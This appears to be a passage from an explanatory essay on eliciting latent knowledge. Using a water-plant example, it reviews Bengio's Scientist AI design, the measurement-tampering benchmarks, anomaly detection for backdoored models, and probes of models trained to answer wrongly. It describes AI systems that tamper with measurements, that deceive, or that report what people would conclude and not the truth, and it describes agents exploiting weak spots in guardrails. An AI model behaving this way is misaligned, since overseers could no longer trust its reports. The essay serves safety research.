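Harris and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a model might discount an implausible evaluator. They reply that describing an evaluator, even a hypothetical one, gives the model some evidence about the feedback, so the model should take the description into account to some extent. They remain uncertain and aim only to improve on ordinary training. For the managers, a description such as "an investigator who tested every tap" may be safer than "an evaluator who knows everything", because such an investigator resembles the evaluators who did supply labels.

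### Training without reliable labels

Other recent methods use no human verdicts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduces internal coherence maximisation, which searches for logically consistent labels that a model can easily predict from one another. The researchers used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels, and the assistant performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision.

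At the plant, the method would search for a coherent way to sort past changes into harmful and safe, and would not directly copy the review teams' mistakes. But "people fell ill" and "doctors diagnosed an illness" are both coherent ways to sort the changes, and the second may be easier to predict because written records describe diagnoses.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods on data where a feature other than truth stood out. They withheld the correct answers from the methods. Some methods used no labels, and others learned from labels on much easier questions. In one test, each method had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the prompt also mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell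 by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points. In another test, the prompts asked whether political statements were factually correct, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

The first result is especially relevant to judged harm because the methods picked up somebody's opinion of an answer instead of whether the answer was true, even though no human label rewarded this. It doesn't show that the methods would report a review team's verdict.

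The methods also had trouble when harms were rare. Canavan and colleagues tested how well they ranked malicious computer commands above safe ones, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were safe, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. A method trained only on simple comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 with a large model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Combining methods helped only in some tests.

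A different approach rewards answers that help to predict other answers. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. The score for the second model's answer is

$$\log P(\text{first answer} \mid \text{second answer}) - \log P(\text{first answer})$$

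If the second answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.1 to 0.4, its score is log 4, or about 1.4. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so informed answers should help more than uninformed ones.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it on these scores. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. This is encouraging for managers who must check a predictor far more capable than they are. An ordinary AI judge, by contrast, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

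A theorem also shows that if all the models share the same prior, honest answering is an equilibrium, which means that no model can expect to gain by changing only its own answers. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected reward. If the priors differ, a similar result holds approximately when there are enough models and experts.

However, the theorem counts a model as honest if it reports its own answer unaltered. If every reporter at the plant has learned to answer with what the review team would conclude, giving that answer is honest in this sense. Such answers would also predict one another very well, so the scores would give the reporters little incentive to mention the metal. The experiment used questions with known answers and restored truthfulness that earlier training had suppressed. It didn't test whether the scores can turn a human simulator into a direct translator.

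The managers might not notice if any of these methods failed. Canavan and colleagues warn that such methods are most useful where nobody has the correct answers, so good results on ordinary benchmarks can be misleading. They give the example of using these methods to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice, where a failure could stay hidden until it became a catastrophe.

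## Separating facts from claims in the training data: the Scientist AI design

A review team's mistaken verdict misleads a reporter only if training treats the verdict as true. In the Scientist AI design, the training data record the verdict as something the team said, and the predictor has to explain why the team said it. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that people can then ask the predictor what happened and get a different answer than if they had asked what somebody would report.

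### How the training data separate facts from claims

The process starts with *contextualisation*, which turns every raw source into one of two kinds of record. A factual record holds a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something at a certain place and time, without implying that the source was right. Most sources become communication acts by default. At the water plant, the records might look like this:

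| Raw source | Record in the training data |
|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Fact: the instrument measured 0.2 milligrams of metal per litre on 3 May |
| Corrosion software | Fact: the program gave this output for these pipes |
| Inspector's report | Communication act: the inspector wrote on 4 June that the change had harmed no residents |
| Resident's post | Communication act: a resident wrote on 9 June that the water tasted odd |

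In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that even scientific observations might need a slightly different syntax, because they can be noisy and experimenters can cheat. For example, the statement "The instrument read 0.2" remains true if the instrument is broken.

Contextualisation is meant to stop a claim from becoming more believable just because people repeat it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. They expect a model trained on the raw text to start making the claim too, but expect a model trained on contextualised data to learn only more about the people who make it.

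The predictor then learns to explain the records. A component called the *Explainer* proposes statements that might explain a record, such as "the inspector did not test any taps", and the predictor estimates how probable each one is. Whenever someone claims X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among its proposals, written in factual syntax. This latent statement has no label, but it affects training because the probability the predictor gives it changes how well the predictor accounts for the claim.

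Suppose another town has already used the new chemical, and the predictor starts with a 0.30 probability that it harmed residents there. The town's inspector detects only 5 percent of such harm and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of harmless cases. The probability that the inspector gives the all-clear is

$$0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.99 = 0.978$$

After reading the all-clear, the predictor should put the probability of harm at

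$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.95}{0.978} \approx 0.29$$

The predictor can therefore forecast the inspector's words almost perfectly without treating them as true. If the inspector caught 90 percent of harm, the same all-clear would lower the probability of harm to about 0.04.

Once training is over, the managers can ask about their own plant in either syntax. If their inspector is as unreliable as the review team, the answers should be:

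| Query about the new chemical | Syntax | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Residents were harmed" | Factual | 0.30 |
| "The inspector reported harm" | Communication act | 0.022 |

Both answers are correct, but the guardrail needs the one in factual syntax. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. The system then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, and withholds the figure.

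Contextualisation helps most with mistaken verdicts. In the earlier example of 1,000 past changes, local teams missed 20 poisonings, and those wrong labels put the direct translator at a 66-bit disadvantage. In contextualised data, the same 20 verdicts become true records of what the teams said. A direct translator can account for them as missed poisonings, so reporting actual harm no longer puts it at a disadvantage.

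This works only if the verdicts don't end up among the facts. If an official database lists the 20 changes as safe and the software treats the database as a set of measurements, the disadvantage returns. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a small percentage of errors would probably make little difference. That is plausible for random errors, but missed harms all lower the estimate. The boundary between facts and claims is also a matter of judgement. LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, while the 2026 paper treats communicated scientific theories as communication acts.

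### Why facts should explain claims

The design assumes that, with enough data, the theories that best explain the records will usually contain facts about the world, not just facts about what people said (Assumption 4.10). Bengio and colleagues argue that the state of the world generally causes people's beliefs, and therefore their claims. One fact can also explain many claims that would otherwise each need their own explanation.

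Suppose five people in a town each report illness with probability 0.9 if the water is contaminated and 0.05 if it is not, and the prior probability of contamination is 0.1. The probability that all five report illness is

$$0.1 \times 0.9^5 + 0.9 \times 0.05^5 \approx 0.059$$

A theory without contamination treats the five reports as unrelated, so it can only give each report its average probability of 0.135. The probability of all five is then 0.135⁵, or about 0.000045. The theory with contamination gives the five reports a probability about 1,300 times higher.

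However, a verdict can also be the common cause. If the inspector announces that the water is contaminated and five people repeat it, the announcement explains their reports just as well as contamination would. To tell the two explanations apart, the predictor needs records that contamination affects even when nobody announces it, such as blood tests or hospital admissions. Suppose pipe chemistry points to contamination in 20 towns where nobody has announced any, and hospital admissions are unusually high in 16 of them. If contamination raises admissions this much in 80 percent of towns, and chance alone does so in 50 percent, the data favour contamination by

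$$\frac{0.8^{16} \times 0.2^{4}}{0.5^{20}} \approx 47$$

The assumption is therefore reasonable for harm that leaves measurable traces, but it has much less support when the harm is ten extra cases of a common disease among a thousand ordinary ones.

The predictor must also interpret the question correctly. It may have a latent variable for the poisoning but might not connect the words "residents were harmed" to it. Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough data and computing power, the predictor will capture the intended meaning of such statements. Bengio and colleagues base this assumption on the language skills of existing models and on the fact that new sentences combine familiar parts.

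The verified facts serve mainly to teach the predictor the syntax for stating a property of the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that whether some theorem is true hardly matters for questions about psychology. The predictor can learn the syntax from theorems and program outputs, and people can then use it to ask about subjects with few verified facts. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine this working well outside the sciences but also "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that a failure would show up as low confidence, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. A predictor that had learned too little about illness would show low confidence, but one that had learned a slightly wrong meaning of "harmed" could be confidently wrong.

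### Confident answers and withheld knowledge

Bengio doesn't claim that the design solves ELK. His 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* treats the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". With enough data and computing power, it should learn to answer "true" or "false" only when the evidence settles the matter, so people can trust those answers. It might still answer "unknown" about something it could deduce, perhaps because it has learned to stop where human reasoning would stop. Bengio considers such a predictor enough for safety, because a guardrail can refuse whenever the predictor answers "unknown".

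The 2026 paper defines this precisely as *epistemic caution*. For a tolerance ρ, a predictor fails on a query if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 but the Bayesian posterior is more than ρ away from that same value. With ρ = 0.05, an answer of 0.022 is a failure if the posterior probability of harm is 0.30, because 0.022 is below 0.025 and 0.30 is above 0.05. The human simulator's answer therefore counts as overconfident, provided the posterior is about actual harm. The paper proves that such failures become rare as training continues, assuming the predictor converges on the posterior for nearly all the queries it will receive.

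Present evidence rarely settles whether a future harm will happen, so Bengio's solution is to ask about its probability. The statement "The posterior probability of harm is between 0.25 and 0.35" is either true or false, because the prior and the data determine the posterior, even if nobody has the computing power to calculate it. According to Claim 4.18 in the 2026 paper, a guardrail can use the predictor's own number to make decisions if it leaves a margin for error. If the number is within 0.01 of the posterior, a report below 0.04 means that the posterior is below the plant's threshold of 0.05.

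This extra step matters because, when a harm is rare, an uninformed estimate can look like a confident "no". A predictor that can't work out the pipe chemistry might put the risk at 0.01 because about 1 percent of changes at water plants hurt people. But when asked whether the full posterior is below 0.05, the same predictor should give an uncertain answer, and the guardrail should then refuse.

These guarantees limit the distance between the predictor and the posterior, but the posterior can be wrong about the world. In the earlier town, the inspector caught 5 percent of harm. If unnoticed harms rarely enter the records, the predictor might estimate that inspectors catch 90 percent, and lower its probability of harm after the all-clear to 0.04 instead of 0.29. It would use the correct meaning of "harmed" and match its posterior, but still underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues do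 model which observations enter the data, so the posterior can allow for unreported harm. But it can estimate the amount only if some of the data provide evidence about it.

The guarantee also allows rare queries on which the predictor is overconfident. An agent searching for plans that pass the guardrail may find those queries. Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that the completely adversarial case is hopeless, because an imperfect guardrail can always be bypassed. His longer-term plan is to train the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that the agent does not learn to exploit places where the guardrail is uncertain.

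The Explainer is meant to bring out knowledge that the predictor has but doesn't report. The predictor can base an answer on the Explainer's statements, and training penalises it if the probabilities it assigns to those statements are inconsistent. Training should therefore penalise an explanation that merely sounds good. This helps only with knowledge the system can put into sentences. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might hold other beliefs in its internal activity, and their definition of epistemic caution doesn't count such hidden knowledge as a failure.

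### How "harmed" could come to mean "judged harmed"

The human-simulator problem could recur because of how people use the word "harmed". It appears mostly in verdicts, such as court rulings, inspection reports and news stories, and seldom in measurements, program outputs or theorems. The training data may therefore contain "residents were harmed" many times inside communication acts but almost never as a verified fact.

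The factual syntax could also acquire the wrong meaning. Every factual record in the data is something somebody measured, computed or proved, so the syntax might come to mean "someone has verified that". The managers would then be asking whether somebody will verify that residents were harmed, which is a question about judged harm even though it doesn't mention an observer.

The compulsory latent statements work against this. They apply the factual syntax to claims that nobody has checked, and for those claims "X is true" usually explains more than "someone has verified X". People say it is raining because it is raining, whether or not a weather station has confirmed it. But a compulsory statement appears only when somebody makes a claim. If the chemical poisons a town and nobody comments on it, no record requires the predictor to estimate whether residents were harmed. An inspector's false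 all-clear would require that estimate, but the predictor must then infer from other evidence that the all-clear was wrong.

Bengio and colleagues rely on *semantic anchoring*. The same words name both the latent fact and the content of people's claims, and the predictor has to use them consistently across paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and logical consequences. "The water destroyed their kidneys" implies "the water harmed them", whether or not anyone knows about it. People also write sentences like "the water had been harming residents for years before anyone noticed", which would make no sense if "harming" meant "noticeably harming".

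This is good evidence against the crudest misreading. It does not rule out a subtler one, "harm that somebody eventually discovers", because that reading, like "diagnosed kidney failure" in the earlier example, is wrong only in cases that nobody finds out about.

Bengio and colleagues expect the longer meaning to end up less probable because it is more complicated. Under a prior that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit, a meaning that takes 20 more bits to describe starts out about a million times less probable, and correctly sorted records don't make up the difference. The argument is strong for an ideal Bayesian, but a neural network doesn't measure complexity by the length of an English definition. If the network already has a detailed model of how people reach verdicts, the longer meaning may be easier to learn.

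Asked after the 2025 talk which part might prove hardest, Bengio said he had arguments that the meanings of latent variables shouldn't drift, but he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested tests comparing those meanings with what a normal language model would mean. The comparison could catch large changes in meaning, but a normal language model learns from the same human verdicts and might share this misreading.

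If semantic anchoring is weak, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to treat the ambiguity as uncertainty. The earlier nine-to-one weighting toward noticed harm narrowly let the chemical through, but equal weights would raise the reported probability to about 0.16, enough for the guardrail to block the chemical. A predictor that gives weight to both meanings of "harmed" is therefore much safer here than one that has settled on the wrong meaning. But the design assumes that the network will keep giving weight to both. A real network might still settle on one, even though training provides little evidence about which is right when nobody notices the harm.

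### The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues also argue that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor that helps cause serious harm. They require *consequence-invariant* training, which never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A predictor trained on a fixed set of past records cannot improve its score this way.

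A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the probability of H by more than a set amount. To bound the chance of getting one, the paper sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad limits how many times larger training can make that share within a band. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training

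$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the bands, so the safety argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Researchers cannot compute either number directly in practice. They could show that R_shell is not small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small.

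To show how small R_shell might be, the paper returns to the mental-health chatbot that harms users gradually. Suppose the guardrail would have to make 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

$$(10^{-2})^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

A shared misreading of "harm" would break this independence. Suppose one predictor in a million takes "harm" to mean "harm that a reviewer would notice in the conversation". If the chatbot's influence is too gradual to notice, that predictor could make all 10,000 errors. The share of dangerous predictors would then be about one in a million, and adding users or conversations wouldn't reduce it.

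Bengio and colleagues call the 1 percent figure merely illustrative. They note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because R_shell is the actual share of predictors that make the whole pattern of errors. The theorem therefore still holds if there is a shared misreading, but there is one less reason to believe that R_shell is tiny.

Appendix C.4 of their paper argues that isolated mistakes about meaning do little damage, and that only drift in meaning coordinated towards H is dangerous. Such drift should be rare because nothing in training rewards it for letting harm through, and because a predictor that steered towards H would have trouble staying consistent across paraphrases and logical consequences.

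This argument works better against a hidden plan to cause harm than against the confusion of actual harm with judged harm. A predictor that confuses the two doesn't have to steer towards anything. Its answers can be consistent because people's verdicts are fairly consistent. Training may also favour this confusion because it predicts most records about harm well. C_bad could then be large even though training never rewards a harmful outcome.

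The design has a further defence, because it requires training to include questions about harm. If the posterior is about actual harm, a predictor that reports judged harm pays for the difference. But the cost might be very small. Suppose questions about harm make up 1 percent of training, 1 percent of those concern concealed harm, and the loss is the squared error. Reporting 0.022 instead of 0.30 then adds only

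$$0.01 \times 0.01 \times (0.30 - 0.022)^2 \approx 0.000008$$

to the average loss. Training would have to come extremely close to the posterior before this ruled out the misreading. Including more questions about concealed harm would raise the cost, but since nobody can compute the posterior exactly, training also needs some other way to estimate how wrong the answers are. Bengio and colleagues give a related warning in Appendix B, where they note that their argument for rarity can collapse if the dangerous errors hardly affect the loss.

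The theorem offers no protection if harm in the posterior itself means judged harm. The paper measures danger by the posterior, so a predictor that matched this posterior would have no loss, and the concealed harm it let through would not count as H. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is a separate question.

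### Whether the impossibility results apply

When Friedl and colleagues extend their results to the Scientist AI, they cite the 2025 version of the design and don't analyse contextualised data. Francis Rhys Ward co-wrote both their paper and the 2026 paper on the Scientist AI.

The Scientist AI design can still produce a human simulator when trained on fixed data. Friedl and colleagues allow for any dataset that developers sample under the available conditions, including one that the predictor's answers cannot change. Fixed data removes a reason for the predictor to influence the world, but a predictor can be a human simulator without that reason.

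Contextualisation makes more difference. The theorem about mistaken labels applies when training rewards an answer for matching a wrong verdict. Here, the inspector's false all-clear is a correct record of what the inspector wrote, so the predictor can match it and still report that residents were harmed. The theorem therefore seems to be a problem for the design only where the training data includes a mistaken verdict as a fact.

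The result for correct labels is harder to avoid. It depends on the assumption that training favors neither the honest agent nor the simulator. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective with exactly one best solution, the posterior, which determines the answer to every question, including those about latent facts. Two predictors that give different probabilities for "residents were harmed" can't both be that solution, so in theory the assumption fails.

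But the posterior depends on the prior. Under one prior, "harmed" might behave like actual harm, and under another, like harm that somebody discovers. Both could fit all the records, and each would give the objective a single best solution. The uncertainty now lies in the prior and the meaning of the words rather than in the training method, so Assumption 4.11 matters again. In practice, training can only approximate the posterior, so it may also fail to distinguish the two predictors.

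Friedl and colleagues' theorems also apply only to predictors that give a single best guess, so a predictor that reports probabilities about latent statements needs a separate proof. They are a serious reason for concern about the design, but they don't refute it.

### From the design to a working system

The 2026 paper specifies requirements for contextualisation but doesn't give a finished algorithm. It supports the design with arguments, not tests on a trained predictor. When LawZero announced the paper in July 2026, it described the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and said the experiments to check those assumptions were proposals. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is building the system step by step and will evaluate each component at increasing scale.

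Bengio described two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. LawZero could train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, from scratch on contextualised data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same sources. It could also continue training a larger existing model with the new data and objective. This would be much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees would no longer apply. Bengio hopes deceptive behaviour will decline as this training continues, without a loss of ability.

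Measuring ability has already proved difficult. Bengio said that most of the openly available models his team had tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data. He suspects their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores after training on contextualised data might therefore have little to do with the Scientist AI design.

Starting from an existing model also makes it harder to learn whether contextualisation prevents the human simulator. Such a model has already learned what "harmed" means from ordinary text, and may have learned to equate harm with what people notice. If it reported judged harm after further training, its earlier training might be the cause. A small model trained from scratch would be a cleaner test of the data format, but it might know too little about pipes and illness to recognise concealed harm.

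## Testing which report a predictor gives

Before the managers rely on their guardrail, they need to find out which probability it reports, no matter how they train it. They need to test it on cases where P(H) and P(J) differ and where they already know the truth. Its record on ordinary changes can't show which one it reports, because the two probabilities are almost equal for those changes.

### Harm that only the tester knows about

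The managers could build a small copy of the plant with old pipes, add the new chemical and measure the metal at the tap. If metal appears while the sensors read normal, they have produced a harm that the sensors miss. They can then give the guardrail a description of the change, without the tap measurement, and ask how likely the water is to make people seriously ill. A direct translator that draws on good knowledge of pipe chemistry should report a high probability, while a human simulator should report a low one.

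Cases from past accidents are easier to get but worse. The predictor may have read about the investigation that exposed an accident, in which case even a reporter that only repeats people's conclusions would report harm. Past accidents also include only the harm that somebody eventually found.

Each harmful case in the test should have a harmless twin with the same sensor readings, such as the same chemical in plastic pipes, because a guardrail that refuses everything would catch every concealed harm. The managers should also check whether the predictor predicts the contamination, by having it forecast the result of a laboratory test of the tap water. If it forecasts metal but the guardrail reports little risk of illness, the error is in the reporter. If it forecasts clean water, the predictor has missed the metal, and the case can't be used to judge the reporter.

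Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned this kind of test into a benchmark. Measurement tampering means that an AI manipulates several measurements so that a result looks good when it isn't. They built four datasets of text, each with several measurements per case:

| Dataset | What the measurements check | How a bad result can look good |
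|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed name of what a program leaves in a "vault" | The program removes the diamond, leaves a hard rock and rewrites the other two checks |
| Generated stories | A bank's website, a call to the bank and a list of transactions | An AI in the story forges the records instead of earning the money |
| Text properties | Whether a rewritten text contains joy, predictions and a film reference | Another instruction put them there |
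| Function correctness | Test cases for a short program | The program passes every test but is wrong |

In the last dataset, for instance, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong. The untrusted part of the diamond data has 20,000 training cases; 40 percent are real good results and 10 percent are faked ones. Roger and colleagues first trained a predictor, meaning a model that predicts the measurements. They then tried to make it detect the true outcome without giving it the true outcomes in the untrusted part.

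Each detector's score is its AUROC, here the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real good result above a randomly chosen fake. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A detector that had learned only whether the measurements look good should score about 0.5, because they look good in both the real results and the fakes.

The simplest methods trained the model on the trusted cases alone, or on all the measurements, faked ones included. Four others tried to exploit the difference between a real result and a fake:

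- *Probing for evidence of tampering* starts from cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that somebody tried to tamper and partly failed. It trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell these cases from trusted ones, in the hope that the probe will also recognise successful tampering.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains a probe to tell trusted good results from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look stranger than real results.
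- *Probing after concept erasure* removes the part of the internal activity that best indicates "all the measurements look good", then trains a probe on what remains.
- *Exclusion fine-tuning* leaves some untrusted cases out when training the overall prediction, so that the model has less reason to base it on signs of tampering.

All four beat the simple methods on the diamond data, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true outcomes. On the stories, the three probing methods helped but stayed far below that probe, which was nearly perfect. Some of the simple methods scored well under 0.5, which means they tended to score the fakes higher than the real cases. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on text properties, and none of the four beat the simple methods on function correctness. In a post about the work, *benchmarks for measurement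 tampering detection*, the researchers say they expect the tampering probe to be useful but call it "not a robust technique".

The result on the stories is the most worrying for the managers. The nearly perfect probe shows that the model's internal activity contained the truth, which the other methods failed to extract. The failure on function correctness is less informative. That model predicted even the measurements poorly, with an AUROC of 0.77 for individual ones, so its internal activity may not have contained information about which programs were wrong.

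The best method also depends on failed tampering leaving contradictory readings. An agent that freezes the plant's logs might leave some, for example by missing one sensor, but the metal leaves none because it never affects a sensor. One reader of the post objected that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. The datasets were also fixed, so no AI was searching for ways to evade the detectors.

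That reader also found only two citations of the paper and was disappointed that so few people had used the benchmark. Research in 2025 and 2026 has pursued a closely related idea, *mechanistic anomaly detection*. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the aim as distinguishing predicted outcomes that are actually good from those where something corrupted the measurements. A detector learns how a network normally produces a good-looking answer and flags cases where the network produces one in a different way.

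In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a detector on models they had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from those of a reliable character, Alice, with an AUROC of about 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many kinds of detectors on similar models. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better tests.

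*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far trusted data account for a model's behaviour on a new case. The method scored 0.98 or more on language models with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. It also worked on models whose internal activity had been disguised to defeat other detectors.

A backdoor and a frozen log both change how the model produces its answer. But when metal gets into the water, the cloudiness sensor reads normal because the water is clear, as it does on any other day. A detector that looks for an unusual cause of the normal reading would find none, so the managers need test cases of accidental concealment as well as tampering.

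They also need to check the reported probabilities themselves. Suppose the guardrail reports 0.012 for every hidden poisoning and 0.011 for every harmless twin. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but the guardrail blocks nothing at a threshold of 0.05. The useful figure is the *miss rate*, the share of concealed harms that the guardrail lets through.

### Asking about the harm and the verdict together

Asking the predictor two questions about the same case is quicker than building a copy of the plant. One question is whether the change will harm residents, and the other is whether the review team will conclude that it did. Bengio and colleagues suggest a similar test for the Scientist AI, comparing its answer to a question in factual syntax with its answer to the matching question about what someone says. They also suggest checking that answers stay the same when questions are paraphrased or translated,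 and that they are consistent when statements contradict or entail one another, including on subjects that the training data cover mostly through people's claims. They report no results from these tests.

Each pair below gives the reported probability of harm, then the reported probability of a verdict of harm:

| Proposed change | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical in old pipes | 0.30, 0.022 | 0.022, 0.022 |
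| Harmless green dye | 0.001, 0.081 | 0.081, 0.081 |
| Pump likely to overdose chlorine | 0.40, 0.41 | 0.41, 0.41 |

The human simulator gives the same answer to both questions in every row. The direct translator's answers differ for the chemical, where the team misses harm, and for the dye, where the team sees harm that isn't there. Its answers hardly differ for the pump, because the team would notice almost any overdose, so equal answers there are no evidence that a predictor is a human simulator.

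Equal answers can mean little even when the observer is very poor. With the detection rate s and false-alarm rate f from before, the gap between the two correct answers is

$$h - P(J) = (1-s)\,h - f\,(1-h)$$

The direct translator and the human simulator report the same probability when h = f/(1 − s + f), where h is the probability of actual harm, s is the share of harmful changes the review team catches, and f is the share of harmless changes it wrongly flags. For a team with s = 0.05 and f = 0.01, this happens at a risk of about 1 percent, where false alarms exactly offset the 95 percent of harmful changes the team misses. A paired test on routine changes at that risk level would get equal answers from both reporters.

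Unequal answers are better evidence that the reporter is a direct translator, but they don't prove it, because a reporter that simulates the panel of toxicologists would also give them. It would put the probability of harm at 0.27 and the probability that the review team finds harm at 0.022. So the managers should ask about the verdicts of several observers, and include cases that even the best of them would miss.

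The managers can run a sharper test by asking for the probability of a compound statement, that the chemical harms residents *and* the review team misses the harm. The correct answer is 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285. A human simulator gives a probability close to zero, because no team concludes that it has overlooked a poisoning. If a reporter puts undetected harm near zero in every case, including cases the managers built to contain it, it is probably reporting the team's verdicts.

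Another reporter might interpret the compound statement correctly and answer 0.285, but still put plain "harm" at 0.022. These answers are inconsistent, because harm that the team misses can't be more likely than harm. The same check would detect a reporter that treats "harmed" as "harmed, and somebody found out". The probabilities of discovered and undiscovered harm should add up to the probability of harm, but for this reporter they would add up to more.

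The managers can also change one part of a case at a time. If they tell the guardrail that the team will receive tests of the tap water, which catch nine in ten metal poisonings, a human simulator's report of harm should rise from 0.022 to about 0.28. A direct translator's should stay at 0.30, since testing the water doesn't make it safer. If they instead give the team no tests but replace the old pipes with plastic, only the visible failure remains. The direct translator's report should then fall to 0.015, while the human simulator's should barely change.

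This test doesn't require anyone to know the true risk. The managers only have to know that the extra evidence doesn't affect the harm, so they need to specify that the team opens the results after the period in question. Otherwise the team might see the metal and shut off the water, and the evidence would reduce the harm.

Paraphrases and translations are weaker tests. They catch a reporter that reacts to particular words, such as one that reports more risk for "poison" than for "make seriously ill". But people's verdicts also change little with the wording, so a human simulator can pass. All of these questions lose value if the managers train on them, since a reporter can learn which answers pass the checks.

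### What a probe finds

A reporter might correctly answer every question the managers think of and fail on others. If the managers could read the harm directly from the predictor's internal activity, they wouldn't have to rely on the answers.

Mallen and colleagues tested whether probes can do this, using 96 models trained across 12 sets of questions. Given addition problems, for example, a model answered correctly when the question named Alice, but when it named Bob, the model accepted a sum only if the first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on the models' internal activity for Alice's questions and then applied them to Bob's.

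The best method recovered 89 percent of the difference in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. When the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, the best method recovered 75 percent. So the models usually still represented the correct answer while giving the wrong one, and a probe could find it on questions harder than any in its training set. The managers would need a probe trained on visible poisonings to generalize in the same way.

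However, some probes in the later layers of the network tracked the model's output instead of the truth. On Alice's questions, the model's output matches the correct answer, so her labels fit a probe for either one. Two methods found probes without labels, using a pattern that separates a statement from its negation. Their probes rarely tracked the output instead of the truth, but were less accurate overall.

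In some of the prompts, the factually wrong answer is arguably correct. One set asks whether Bob *thinks* that a city is the capital of its region, and the model has learned that Bob always picks the largest city. If the city is the largest but not the capital, "Yes" is a fair report of Bob's opinion. A probe that finds the real capital gives a fact about the world, even though the prompt asked about a belief. The managers want the same separation between the metal and the review team's view of it.

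But it separates the truth only from Bob's opinion. Alice is right in every training example, so "what is true" and "what Alice would say" are always the same. A probe might have found what a well-informed person would say. On the concealed poisoning, it would then report what an expert would conclude, which could be wrong because experts can miss the metal too.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, offer four criteria for treating something inside a language model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model relies on it. They draw on experiments showing that individual criteria are inadequate on their own. A representation of expert opinion would often be accurate and could be coherent and cover many subjects, so the use criterion is more helpful for distinguishing it from a representation of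 the facts.

Suppose the managers find a pattern inside the predictor that seems to represent poisoning, and they artificially strengthen it. If the pattern represents the poisoning itself, the predictor should forecast more hospital admissions, even where nobody suspects the water. If it represents the team's verdict, forecasts of alarming reports from the team should increase, while forecast admissions should change much less. The managers could also adapt Roger and colleagues' concept erasure, removing the pattern that best predicts the team's verdict and testing whether a probe can still find the harm.

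Both tests still need cases in which every observer is wrong. Without such cases, a probe for the facts and a probe for the best available opinion would give the same readings.

### Asking another model to read the activity

A probe covers one question, which somebody has to choose in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's internal activity as input and answer any question about it in ordinary words. They trained each oracle on about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in guessing the words before or after a passage.

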